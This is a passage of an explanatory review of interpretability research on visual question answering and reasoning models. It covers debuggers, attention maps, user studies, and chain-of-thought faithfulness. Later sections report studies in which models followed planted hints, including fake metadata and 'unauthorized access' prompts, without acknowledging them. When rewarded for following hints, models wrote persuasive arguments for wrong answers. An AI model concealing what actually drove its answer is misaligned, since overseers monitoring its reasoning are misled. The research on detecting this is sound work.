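If the chair's probability of "no" is, say, 0.90, then P(yes) is 1 − 0.69 × 0.90, or about 0.38. Training can then adjust the vision model to bring P(yes) closer to 1. Making "yes" more likely for either object has this effect, so training also raises the chair's probability of "yes", whatever the chair is made of. Only other training questions can undo that. The repair worked in this case, since the trained model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the laptop. In the samples that Wan and colleagues inspected, vision-model errors fell by 6 percentage points on GQA and 7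 on NLVR2.

### Automating the search

VDebugger, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, automates the search for faults in visual programs. It runs a program one line at a time and records each line, any change in the program's variables and any error message. A language model called the critic reads this record and estimates the probability that the program is correct. If the probability is too low, the critic marks the part of the code it identifies as faulty. A second model, the refiner, rewrites only that part, and VDebugger runs the program again. It makes up to three attempts.

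In one example, the question was whether the skiers in a photograph wore jackets of the same colour. The recorded list of jacket colours contained two different values, but the program returned "yes". The critic marked the last line as faulty, and the refiner rewrote it.

To train the two models, Wu and colleagues needed programs with faults in known places. They started with programs that gave the right answer, removed a random part and had a language model fill the gap. Where the model's prediction was uncertain, they blocked its top choice to make the mistakes more varied. They kept the new version only if the answer became wrong. This procedure reverses the replacement test and produced 47,678 pairs of programs.

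VDebugger was better at finding faults than at repairing them. In a manual check of 59 GQA examples, its critic model had marked the right place in 74%. Its refiner model repaired between 10% and 57% of wrong programs, depending on the dataset.

| Average over six datasets | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the critic judged correctly | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| Wrong programs the refiner repaired | 30.7% | 31.8% |

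The record therefore helped detect errors but made little difference in repairing them. Overall, VDebugger raised the accuracy of programs written by the small CodeLlama models by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The critic receives only text, so if a detector labels a shiny cylinder as a sphere, every later line may be consistent with that mistake, and only someone who can see the picture would notice. The critic can sometimes catch a vision error if the output is implausible. In one case it flagged the answer "vanity", and the refiner rewrote the program to query the vision model differently.

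### Looking at the right object

The vision-language models of 2026 have no named modules, but their reasoning text often makes claims about the picture, and researchers can change those claims. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a true, false or neutral sentence at the start of the reasoning text of ten open models, then let each model continue with the picture still available. For a photograph of someone in a black cap, for example, the false sentence described the cap as red.

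The results cover only questions that a model answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with the true one. On photographs, the models still answered correctly 94% of the time after a neutral sentence. After a false sentence, they gave the right answer 50% of the time and the answer it implied 46% of the time. They did no better on questions they had originally answered with a probability above 0.99. When a written description replaced the photograph, they recovered from the false sentence 86% of the time.

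Lyu and colleagues tested whether models adopted the false claim because the planted sentence drew attention away from the picture. They fed the finished reasoning texts back through four of the models and measured how much attention weight went to the picture in four middle layers, over roughly the first hundred words after the planted sentence. For each model, they compared texts that recovered with texts that adopted the false claim, separately for photographs, charts and mathematics problems. Nine of the twelve comparisons showed no clear difference. In the other three, the texts that recovered had 30% to 36% more attention on the picture.

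For two models, they also measured attention to the object in question, using 159 photographs with known boxes around the objects. They divided the attention density inside the box by the density outside it. If a box covers 10% of the picture and gets 30% of the attention, the ratio is (30/10) ÷ (70/90), or about 3.9.

| Model | Texts that recovered | Texts that adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.1 | 1.5 |
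| MiMo-VL-7B | 3.8 | 3.9 |

A correct-looking attention map is evidence of a correct step only if such maps are more common when the step is correct. They were not for MiMo, so a bright patch on the cap does not help predict whether the model will use the cap's real colour. For InternVL, brighter patches were associated with recovery, but attention was concentrated on the object even when the model adopted the false claim. Doubling the attention to the picture also failed to help, changing the recovery rate by −2.7 percentage points for InternVL and +0.5 for MiMo.

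A map also can't show whether a model detected the colour but didn't use it, or never detected it. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from each model's internal numbers at the end of the false sentence. For InternVL, the classifier did no better than a guess based on the false sentence alone, while for MiMo it did about 11 points better. So at that point, InternVL may not yet have represented the correct colour in a form that a simple classifier could read.

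The models seem to have lacked the habit of checking the text against the picture. Lyu and colleagues trained InternVL and MiMo on examples of reasoning that compares the false sentence with the picture and corrects it. Across all three types of question, recovery rose from 61% to 88% for InternVL and from 70% to 85% for MiMo. Training on the same questions with true sentences was much less effective, and it lowered MiMo's recovery to 59%.

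The planted sentences may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. The models were also fairly small. Within one family, recovery on photographs rose from 14% for the smallest model to 50% for the largest, so the leading commercial systems may do better.

### Sorting failures by their answers

Other researchers have classified failures without using any intermediate outputs. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People find these questions easy and answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. The researchers then classified 8,573 failures from 24 of the models.

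| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53% | misreading which way a person is facing |
| Latent inference | 41% | misjudging someone's intention |
| Reasoning | 5% | misjudging whether one person can see another |

Claude Opus 5 chose the main cause of each failure from a list, after seeing the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The labels are therefore inferences from wrong answers, and many wrong answers have more than one possible cause. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered that a diver could see a fish because it was in front of the diver with nothing in the way, but the fish was behind the diver. The model may have misread which way the diver was facing, which is a perception error, or misjudged the line of sight, which is a reasoning error.

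Even so, the labels seem to contain some information. When Guo and colleagues gave models tools, including ones for cropping and enlarging pictures, total failures fell from 944 to 759, and those labelled as missed cues fell from 154 to 110. Failures labelled as mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101. This makes sense, because enlarging a flat picture can reveal a small detail but adds no information about depth.

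The figure for reasoning is low partly because Guo and colleagues excluded questions that required calculation or specialist knowledge. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about failures in mathematics or science.

### What each record can locate

Readers can spot a wrong operation in a layout or program, a wrong region in a map or box, and a wrong value in a displayed number or short answer. It is harder to locate a step that misuses a correct output. This is easier with visual programs, because many of the outputs are used by ordinary code that people can read. In the skiing example, even if both jacket colours were correct, a reader could still see the mistake in the last line.

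When a neural network uses the output, the developer has to find the fault by elimination. If TbD-net's mask is on the right object but the network reports the wrong shape, the fault must be in the Query module or the final classifier, the only steps left. Elimination doesn't work as well for a vision-language model, because the whole picture and all the earlier text stay available at every step. Lyu and colleagues could trace wrong answers to a false sentence because they had planted the sentence and knew the right answer.

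## User studies of attention maps and module outputs

Hu and colleagues tested how clear people found the displays of Stack-NMN and MAC, and whether the displays helped them judge if the model's answer was right. Users often have only the display to go on, whereas a developer looking for a fault usually knows the right answer and can take as long as necessary.

### Two tests of the same displays

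The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $0.50 per example. They saw either Stack-NMN's module names, highlighted words and outputs, or MAC's highlighted words and image maps.

In the clarity test, workers rated 200 examples from each model on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the prediction test, they saw 100 examples that each model got right and 100 that it got wrong, and judged whether the model would be right without seeing its answer.

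| Model | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with layout supervision | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6% to 61.4% |
| Stack-NMN without it | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8% to 69.2% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6% to 63.4% |

People found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC, but the version with layout supervision had both the highest clarity rating and the lowest prediction score of the three models. Only Stack-NMN without layout supervision clearly beat guessing, since the intervals for the other two models include 50%. Hu and colleagues concluded that their model was easier to understand by both subjective and objective measures, but the evidence for the objective part is weak.

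### How much the scores can support

If a share p of n independent judgements is correct, the 95% interval is about:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Stack-NMN without layout supervision, p is 0.625. With n = 200, the standard error is 0.0342 and the margin is 0.067, the same margin Hu and colleagues published. The other two margins also match 200 judgements. The scores therefore correspond to 125 correct predictions for the version without layout supervision, 113 for MAC and 109 for the supervised version.

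To compare two models, one has to combine their uncertainties. The unsupervised Stack-NMN led MAC by 0.060, and the margin on that difference is:

1.96 × √(0.0342² + 0.0351²) = 0.096

The true difference between MAC and Stack-NMN could be anything from 3.6 points in MAC's favour to 15.6 points in Stack-NMN's. The two versions of Stack-NMN differ by 8.0 points, also with a margin of 9.6 points. Neither difference is statistically significant. A study would need about 1,050 judgements per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points.

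These calculations treat every judgement as independent. If a few workers made most of the predictions, the real margins are wider.

The difference in clarity between Stack-NMN and MAC is much less likely to be due to chance. Even if each model received 200 independent ratings and workers used only the highest and lowest ratings, making the scores as variable as possible, the margin of error on the 0.87-point gap between MAC and the unsupervised Stack-NMN would be only about 0.27. The 0.14-point gap between the two versions of Stack-NMN could more easily be due to chance.

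Even the best prediction score would be of little use to an auditor. The unsupervised Stack-NMN answers 93% of CLEVR questions correctly, so it gets about 70 wrong in every 1,000. A reader who correctly judges 62.5% of both the right and the wrong answers would flag 44 of those 70 mistakes, but would also flag 349 right answers. Only 11% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 7% of all answers.

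### Why the clearest display might not help

Hu and colleagues suggested that the supervised network may have imitated the expert layouts without solving the problem that way, so its display revealed little about when it would fail. The unsupervised network learned to choose layouts only by whether they helped it get the answer right.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because supervising the layout does not ensure that each module does its stated job. But the supervised network lost less accuracy when it ran only the displayed modules, so in that respect its display was closer to the actual computation. Since the network mostly ran the modules it displayed, the problem must lie in what those modules do if the explanation is right. Hu and colleagues could have tested this by comparing both versions' module outputs with the known contents of the scenes. The difference they were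 trying to explain may also be due to chance.

Another possibility is that some failures are harder to spot. The test for each model used that model's own mistakes, and MAC gets only 1.1% of questions wrong, compared with 7% for the unsupervised Stack-NMN. A more accurate model's mistakes may be subtler, such as misjudging the colour of a half-hidden object, and may leave less trace in the maps.

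The clarity ratings don't isolate the effect of modules either. MAC always displayed twelve unnamed steps, more than Stack-NMN's average, and people might have rated it higher if the display had left out steps that did not affect the answer.

The prediction test also lacked a group that saw only the picture and the question. Such a group might score above 50% by noticing which questions look difficult. In two studies of other models, people who saw no explanation scored about 54% and 57% on similar tests. Those studies used different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the displays may have contributed little to the 54.5% and 56.5% scores in Hu and colleagues' study.

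### Learning a model's habits

Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a network that answers questions about photographs and has attention maps over both the picture and the question. They included people who saw no explanation. Each of their 280 workers saw a single question, such as "What room is this?", paired with 50 photographs for practice and then 50 for the test. After each practice guess, some workers found out what the model had done.

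| Task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether the model is right | 63% | 76% |
| Predicting its exact answer | 21% | 51% |

Some workers also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), its attention maps, or a Grad-CAM heat map. None of these led to a statistically significant improvement on either task, whether workers saw them throughout, only in practice, or only in the test.

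People learned patterns in the model's answers from feedback. For example, it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and bases its counts of people on the general layout of the scene. An attention map for one photograph doesn't reveal these patterns, because they appear only across many answers.

The study could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanations. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, reports two workers for each question in each condition. With seven questions, that is only 14 people per condition. The benefit of feedback was large enough to detect even with this small sample.

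The model's answer probabilities did contain information about its failures. A small neural network given the probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers predicted failures with 81% accuracy. With only the top five probabilities, the ones shown in the bar chart, accuracy was 61%. The chart therefore left out most of the useful information.

Another small network combined the question with the Grad-CAM heat map and scored 73%, compared with 65% for one that combined the question with ordinary image features. The heat maps may therefore contain clues that people missed, although these networks trained on tens of thousands of examples and people had 50.

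*It Takes Two to Tango* also tested 88 people before they had any practice with the model. They predicted that it would be right 75% of the time, but it was right 62% of the time. Their predictions were about 54% accurate after weighting right and wrong answers equally. People who start out trusting a model too much need a display that exposes its mistakes.

In another experiment, some people practised on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer, while others practised on single photographs. The groups made the model's tendencies easier to see, and people who practised on them guessed its answer 69% of the time during practice, compared with 49% for the others. But in the test, which used single photographs, they scored only 42%, compared with 51% for the others. As with the clarity ratings, a display that made the model seem easier to understand did not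 make it easier to predict. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they also found it easy to see patterns in the explanations where none existed.

### Why people misread attention maps

In a larger study, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) also asked workers to predict whether a model would answer questions about photographs correctly. Attention maps did not help. Workers who saw them were right 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for workers who saw no maps.

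Each group made at least 3,000 judgements, so this study could detect smaller effects. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points, and the maps would be unlikely to have helped by more than about two points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because five people judged each example.

People tended to expect a right answer when the attention map highlighted the part of the picture that a person would look at. Ray and colleagues compared each map with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so this similarity was almost useless for predicting whether an answer was right.

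In one example, the question was what kind of truck a photograph showed. The attention map highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck. The map showed reasonably well where the model had attended, and people took it as evidence that the model had recognised what was there.

Making the maps look more human does not solve this problem, because the maps then look more convincing for wrong answers as well as right ones. Ray and colleagues trained a separate network to produce maps like the human ones. Their correlation with the human maps rose to 0.57 when the model was right and to 0.54 when it was wrong.

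Evidence on how people read heat maps is somewhat inconsistent. *HIVE* (2021), a study of image classifiers, found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well a Grad-CAM map picked out the object. People may instead compare a map with the one they would expect for each possible answer. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment based on this idea, in which one group guessed a classifier's answers from its maps and another drew the maps they would expect.

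### Adding a warning

Ray and colleagues also gave people an error map, which highlights regions that the model is likely to misinterpret. They trained a separate network to predict the model's failures from the picture, the question, the attention weights and the scores for the possible answers, then used Grad-CAM to find the regions that contributed most to a prediction of failure. For the dump truck, the error map highlighted the truck, a sign that the model might answer incorrectly even though its attention was on the right region.

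| Display | Overall accuracy | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Best attention map and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The "best" attention map came from the part of the model whose attention differed most between right and wrong answers. With this map and the error map, people caught 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, so some of the gain came from people being more suspicious of every answer. With the human-like map and the error map, people caught more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. Ray and colleagues describe the overall benefit as a 30% improvement, but accuracy rose by only about three percentage points.

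The network that predicted failures was about 70% accurate by itself. People would probably have done better to follow its predictions than to interpret the maps. A direct warning can also help with written explanations. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), adding a score for the quality of each explanation improved people's judgements of vision-language models by 11.1 points.

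Ray and colleagues described a fake attention map that is bright in the centre when a second network predicts that the model will answer correctly, and random when it predicts a wrong answer. The fake map scored 14.5 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, while the best real attention map scored 3.9. Like the highlighted punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, the fake map would help people decide when to trust the model without showing how it reached its answer.

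### Artificial tasks and real decisions

Bad maps may do more harm in some tasks than in others. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people learned to predict a classifier's answers from examples. Those whose examples came with uninformative heat maps did worse than those who saw no maps.

But Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that adding heat maps to a model's age estimates did not significantly change how accurately people judged ages from photographs, or how much they trusted the model. This was true even when the maps were random. Seeing the model's estimates did make people more accurate.

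The difference may come from how much attention people paid to the maps. Someone who has to predict a model's answer has a reason to study its explanation, while someone estimating an age can ignore it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this kind of difference directly with photographs of 24 plates of food.

In the artificial task, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge that a plate's fat content was above a given percentage. In the real task, 102 people made that judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The AI was a simulation that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

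| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more, artificial task | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more, real task | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks, so the artificial task did not predict which explanation they would trust when making decisions. In the real task, most people trusted the ingredient lists more but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The artificial task did not reveal this difference in performance, because people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

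They suggest that the ingredient lists took more effort to check. People predicting the AI's answer had to make that effort, while people making their own decisions could accept the recommendation without it. This fits a smaller study in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the artificial task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations.

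The explanations still helped overall. People made correct decisions 74% of the time with recommendations and explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% without the AI. The experiment did not use attention maps or module outputs, so it is better evidence about how people use explanations than about any particular display.

Hu and colleagues used a rating and an artificial task that made people study the steps, and both measures have the weaknesses that Buçinca and colleagues identified. Someone using Stack-NMN to get answers might look at its maps less carefully and catch fewer mistakes than the paid workers did. However, regular users would also learn the model's habits, and in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments, learning a model's habits helped people much more than explanations did.

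Ratings of helpfulness can mislead in the same way as ratings of trust. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), people rated each explanation and then predicted whether the model would be right. People who gave higher ratings made better predictions when the model was right but worse ones when it was wrong. One would expect this if people call an explanation helpful when it convinces them that the model is right.

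The same study gives some reason for optimism about attention maps that people can edit. Participants' predictions improved substantially when they could edit the model's attention and see what happened. Editing a map lets a person test how the model uses it.

### Newer systems

Attention is still a weak guide to correctness in recent models. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles for multimodal language models, reports a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and answering correctly. When the models were wrong, the correct option received about as much attention as the one they chose, so a viewer who did not know the answer could not have identified it from the attention.

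The closest recent counterpart to Hu and colleagues' study gave better results. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) built CoExVQA, a system that answers questions about scanned pages in three steps. It produces a heat map of the parts of the page relevant to the question, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer. The last step reads the answer using only the contents of the box, so the box is part of the computation that produces the answer.

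Indrehus and colleagues tested the display on 17 people. When they showed the system's answer, participants recognised 88% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones. When they hid the answer and asked participants to work it out from the page and the explanations, participants found the correct answer 88% of the time if the system had been right and 15% if it had been wrong. Participants' average confidence also fell, from 6.4 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale.

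These scores are much higher than those for Stack-NMN, but the test was easier because people could see the page and the system's answer, so they could often check the answer by reading. Every group in the study saw explanations, so we can't tell how much the boxes helped. The 91% comes from only two wrong answers, each judged by 17 people.

There is still good reason to expect these boxes to be more useful than the attention maps that Ray and colleagues tested. On one collection of documents, the box covered on average 70% of the correct answer's area when the system was right and 13% when it was wrong. A reader can also compare the text in the box with the system's answer. In one example, the box was in the right place but the system read "10,596" as "10,646", a mistake anyone could catch by looking at the box.

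People found the heat map less useful than the box. On a seven-point scale, they rated the box's quality 6.2 when the system was right and 2.9 when it was wrong, and the heat map's relevance 4.4 and 2.3. They also tended to agree that some heat maps looked plausible but highlighted irrelevant regions. The heat map is harder to check because it shows only roughly which regions the system treated as relevant, while the box marks a specific location for the answer.

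The design made the system less accurate. On a larger collection of documents, CoExVQA answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for a similar model that could read the whole page and gave no explanation. The readable steps would be worth this loss only if users caught many of the additional mistakes.

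## How much of a language model's reasoning is in its text

CoExVQA's last step receives only the box, but a language model writing its final answer can use the question and the results of calculations it never put into words. Researchers therefore have to test whether the written steps help produce the answer (premise 1) and whether each step does what its wording describes (premise 2).

### Planted hints

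In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic published results for two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. In one example, Claude answered D to the original question but C after the researchers added fake metadata that listed C as the answer. Its reasoning text did not mention the metadata. In other hints, the researchers told the model that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and the correct answer was a certain letter.

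| Hints acknowledged | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Prompts like the "unauthorized access" one | 41% | 19% |

The texts that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

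The rates depend on how researchers run the test. When *Lie to Me* repeated it on R1, 74.8% of the responses acknowledged the hint. The study gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the online service that ran R1 may have updated the model, and the language model that judged the texts used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even at the higher rate, about one response in four did not acknowledge a hint that had influenced the answer.

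Newer models still follow planted hints, and they acknowledge wrong hints more often than right ones. Results from right hints are harder to interpret, because a model that missed a question once may get it right on a second try without using the hint, and then it has nothing to acknowledge. For many of the newest commercial models, researchers can read only a summary of the reasoning, so if the hint isn't mentioned, they can't tell whether the model left it out or the summary did.

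A model that omits a hint from its reasoning text may still use the rest of that text to reach its answer. Suppose a hint favours option B. The model writes sound arguments against A and D, then chooses B over C because of the hint, without mentioning it. The text is incomplete, but changing the arguments against A and D might still change the answer. A hint test could not detect this, because it changes only the prompt, not the text. Anthropic separately observed that the models seldom used the unfaithful texts to reach their answers, but this doesn't follow from the omission.

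Anthropic also trained models on questions with planted hints and rewarded them for choosing the hinted wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings, less than 2% of their texts included an acknowledgment of this. Instead, the texts often contained an argument for the wrong answer. For example, given a medical question and a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer, a model might write a long case against fish. Premise 2 fails here because the argument reads like the reason for the answer, when the reason was the hint. As with a find module trained only on final answers, the training did not reward an accurate account.

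### The advantage of a step

To find out whether a particular step affected the answer, researchers can compare what the model does with and without it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this with three quantities from reinforcement learning:

- The value, V(s), is the probability of a chosen outcome if the model continues from the text s.
- The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the probability of that outcome if the step a comes next and the model continues from there.
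- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the change in probability that comes from adding the step.

The outcome can be a correct answer or the model's original answer. Du and colleagues mostly used the original answer, which shows what moved the model towards its conclusion even when the conclusion was wrong.

Researchers estimate these probabilities by repeated sampling, since they can't read them directly from the model. They cut the text off just before a step, have the model continue it 50 times, and count how many continuations reach the original answer. Then they do the same with the step included.

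In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model working on a competition geometry problem stopped twice to check itself, in remarks that look equally important. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on the probability of its final answer (an advantage of zero). Later it wrote, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". It then found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94% (an advantage of 0.42).

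With 50 continuations, 52% is 26 and 94% is 47. The margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/50 + 0.94 × 0.06/50) = 0.15

The effect of the second remark is therefore much too large to be due to chance. Smaller effects are harder to detect, since the margin is about 0.20 when both probabilities are close to one half. In a text of 400 steps, testing every step separately with a 5% error rate would also flag about 20 steps that had no effect.

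Du and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for lasting changes. They divided the sequence of values into flat stretches and called a step consequential if the value jumped there from one stretch to the next and the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1. By this standard, only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, were consequential with thinking mode off, when the model does not write a long reasoning text before its response. The share was lower with thinking mode on.

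Even so, almost every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, which is good evidence for premise 1 on those problems. Responses to easier problems had them less often. In correct responses written without thinking mode, steps in which the model expressed uncertainty or checked its work were most often consequential. In incorrect responses, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often made up an answer at the end instead of building towards it.

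### What a low advantage means

A step can have almost no advantage and still be essential. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24 = 408. It does this correctly 99% of the time, and then reaches the right final answer 98% of the time. The value is about 0.97 (0.99 × 0.98) before the calculation and 0.98 after it, so the advantage is about 0.01. But if a researcher changed 408 to 508, the final answer would probably be wrong.

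The advantage is small because the model was almost certain to write the correct number anyway. Du and colleagues similarly point out that when a strong model evaluates a logical expression, each part of the calculation may be necessary even though none changes the expected result. A low advantage is therefore weak evidence that a step didn't matter, although a high one is good evidence that it did. A researcher has to replace a predictable step with a wrong one to find out whether the answer depends on it.

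Measuring advantage can also reveal that a cue has made consequential steps rarer, which a hint test misses. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 anecdotes in which most readers had agreed that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting that the author was not. The share of answers that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

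In one response with the cue, the probability of the final answer stayed close to 1 throughout. If such a text mentions the cue, it counts as faithful in a hint test, even though no step changed the model's likely answer. A text can acknowledge a hint or contain useful reasoning without doing both.

### Answers that are likely from the start

Du and colleagues also tracked how the probability of a correct answer changed over a response. They called it high at a step if about 32 or more of 50 continuations from there were correct, enough to be confident that the model was more likely than not to answer correctly. The probability was high throughout 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. Without thinking mode, this share also rose with model size, but by less, from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest.

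They conclude that both changes work mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". This goes further than the evidence allows, because the value at the first step comes from continuations in which the model writes out its reasoning. If the model solves a problem nine times out of ten by writing 200 steps, the value is 0.9 before it has written any of them. A high starting value shows that success was likely, but the model may still have needed the text to solve the problem.

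The 61% may also be too high. To save computing time, Du and colleagues left out thinking-mode responses longer than 600 steps, which were 19% of the total and probably came from harder problems. If the probability did not stay high throughout any of them, the share falls to 49% (0.61 × 0.81), which is still twice the share without thinking mode.

Wrong answers developed differently: they were likely from the start in 1% to 3% of wrong responses without thinking mode and in 12.4% with it. With thinking mode, the model moved toward its wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Such a text often has no single bad step for an auditor to find, because the error builds up over several steps.

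### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could tell from the wording which steps mattered, such as the self-check that mattered in the geometry example. They had language models read the text and rate the importance of each step. Some were ordinary models used as judges. Others, called critics, had additional training on thousands of steps whose effects the team had already measured.

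Scores from 0 to 1 measured how well the ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02, because few steps are consequential. A perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because the effects were measured from a limited number of continuations. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the achievable maximum on problems like those used for training. The trained critics did better, but mainly on wrong answers.

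| Ranking | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Achievable maximum | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Suppose a critic reads 1,000 steps and picks the five it rates most important. For wrong answers to familiar kinds of problems, about three of the five would be consequential on average, compared with fewer than one for right answers.

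The critics may have done better on wrong answers because mistakes are easier to recognise than good ideas. They may also have learned the shortcut of picking the step that states the final answer, which is easy to spot and often consequential in wrong responses. If so, they understood wrong reasoning less well than their scores suggest.

Larger critics were not much better than small ones, so more reading ability may not help identify important steps. The importance of a step depends on what the model would have written without it, which the text does not show. A person reading the text has the same limitation, and may understand every step of a correct solution without knowing which one the correct answer depended on.

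### Writing after the answer is settled

Advantage compares only final answers, so it cannot show whether a model had already worked out its answer internally. Researchers call a model's text performative if the model has reached an answer but the text continues as though it had not.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether nine open models commit to the right answer before writing it. They used the logit lens, which converts the numbers inside a model partway through its calculation into word probabilities, as the model normally does only at the end. They counted a model as committed if the right answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a written step, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text.

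Suppose the internal probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step text, but the answer first appears in writing at step 8. The two measures agree at steps 1 and 2, when neither has reached the answer, and at steps 8 to 10, when both have, so the agreement is 50%. Over seven collections of reasoning problems, the average agreement was 61.9%. Agreement varied more between collections than between models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, had 90% agreement on one set of knowledge questions and 4% on a set of planning problems.

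Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was a step that barely changed the internal probability, which they interpret as text written after the model had settled on its answer. In a check of 314 responses, the committed answer never changed during such a step, which is partly to be expected because they had selected these steps for causing little change.

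The researchers got better evidence by replacing steps that fell only into this category with other text. Final accuracy changed by just 0.2 percentage points, no more than chance would explain. So premise 1 appears to fail for much of this writing. If one of these steps contains "let me double-check", a reader has no reason to believe that the answer would have changed if the check had failed.

The 61.9% figure is harder to interpret. A mismatch can also occur when the text contains the answer but the internal probability is low, which may only mean that the logit lens failed to detect the answer. A text that discusses the right option before choosing it may count as having reached the answer. The logit lens also tracked only the right answer, so it could not show when a model settled on a wrong one. The study gives stronger evidence that many late steps are unnecessary than that models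 have settled on their answers by any particular point.

Training a model to write long reasoning did not reliably improve agreement. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. After training, agreement was almost unchanged for the smallest model (from 72.4% to 71.9%), rose for the middle one (from 50.1% to 55.7%) and fell for the largest (from 66.3% to 55.7%).

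They also found that agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy the most. This suggests that at least some of the text is not performative, though the early steps could determine the result while the later ones repeat or justify it. The later steps can still help an auditor check whether the reasoning is sound.

### Why hard problems need written steps

Even when every written step is useful, much of a language model's calculation does not appear in its text. The model computes each word by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers, and it can use many of these numbers directly when computing later words. A model answering a question about colored objects might therefore identify the cyan sphere while writing about the gray block, then use that result several words later without mentioning it.

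However, the design of most language models limits how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all leading models, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. When the model computes a new word, layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for any previous word, but not what layer 30 computed. A result from a late layer can return to the first layer only if the model writes it down, because the model takes each written word as new input.

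*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading the text on this limit. If a problem requires a long enough series of dependent steps, the model has to use its text as working memory, so Premise 1 must be true of at least part of the text.

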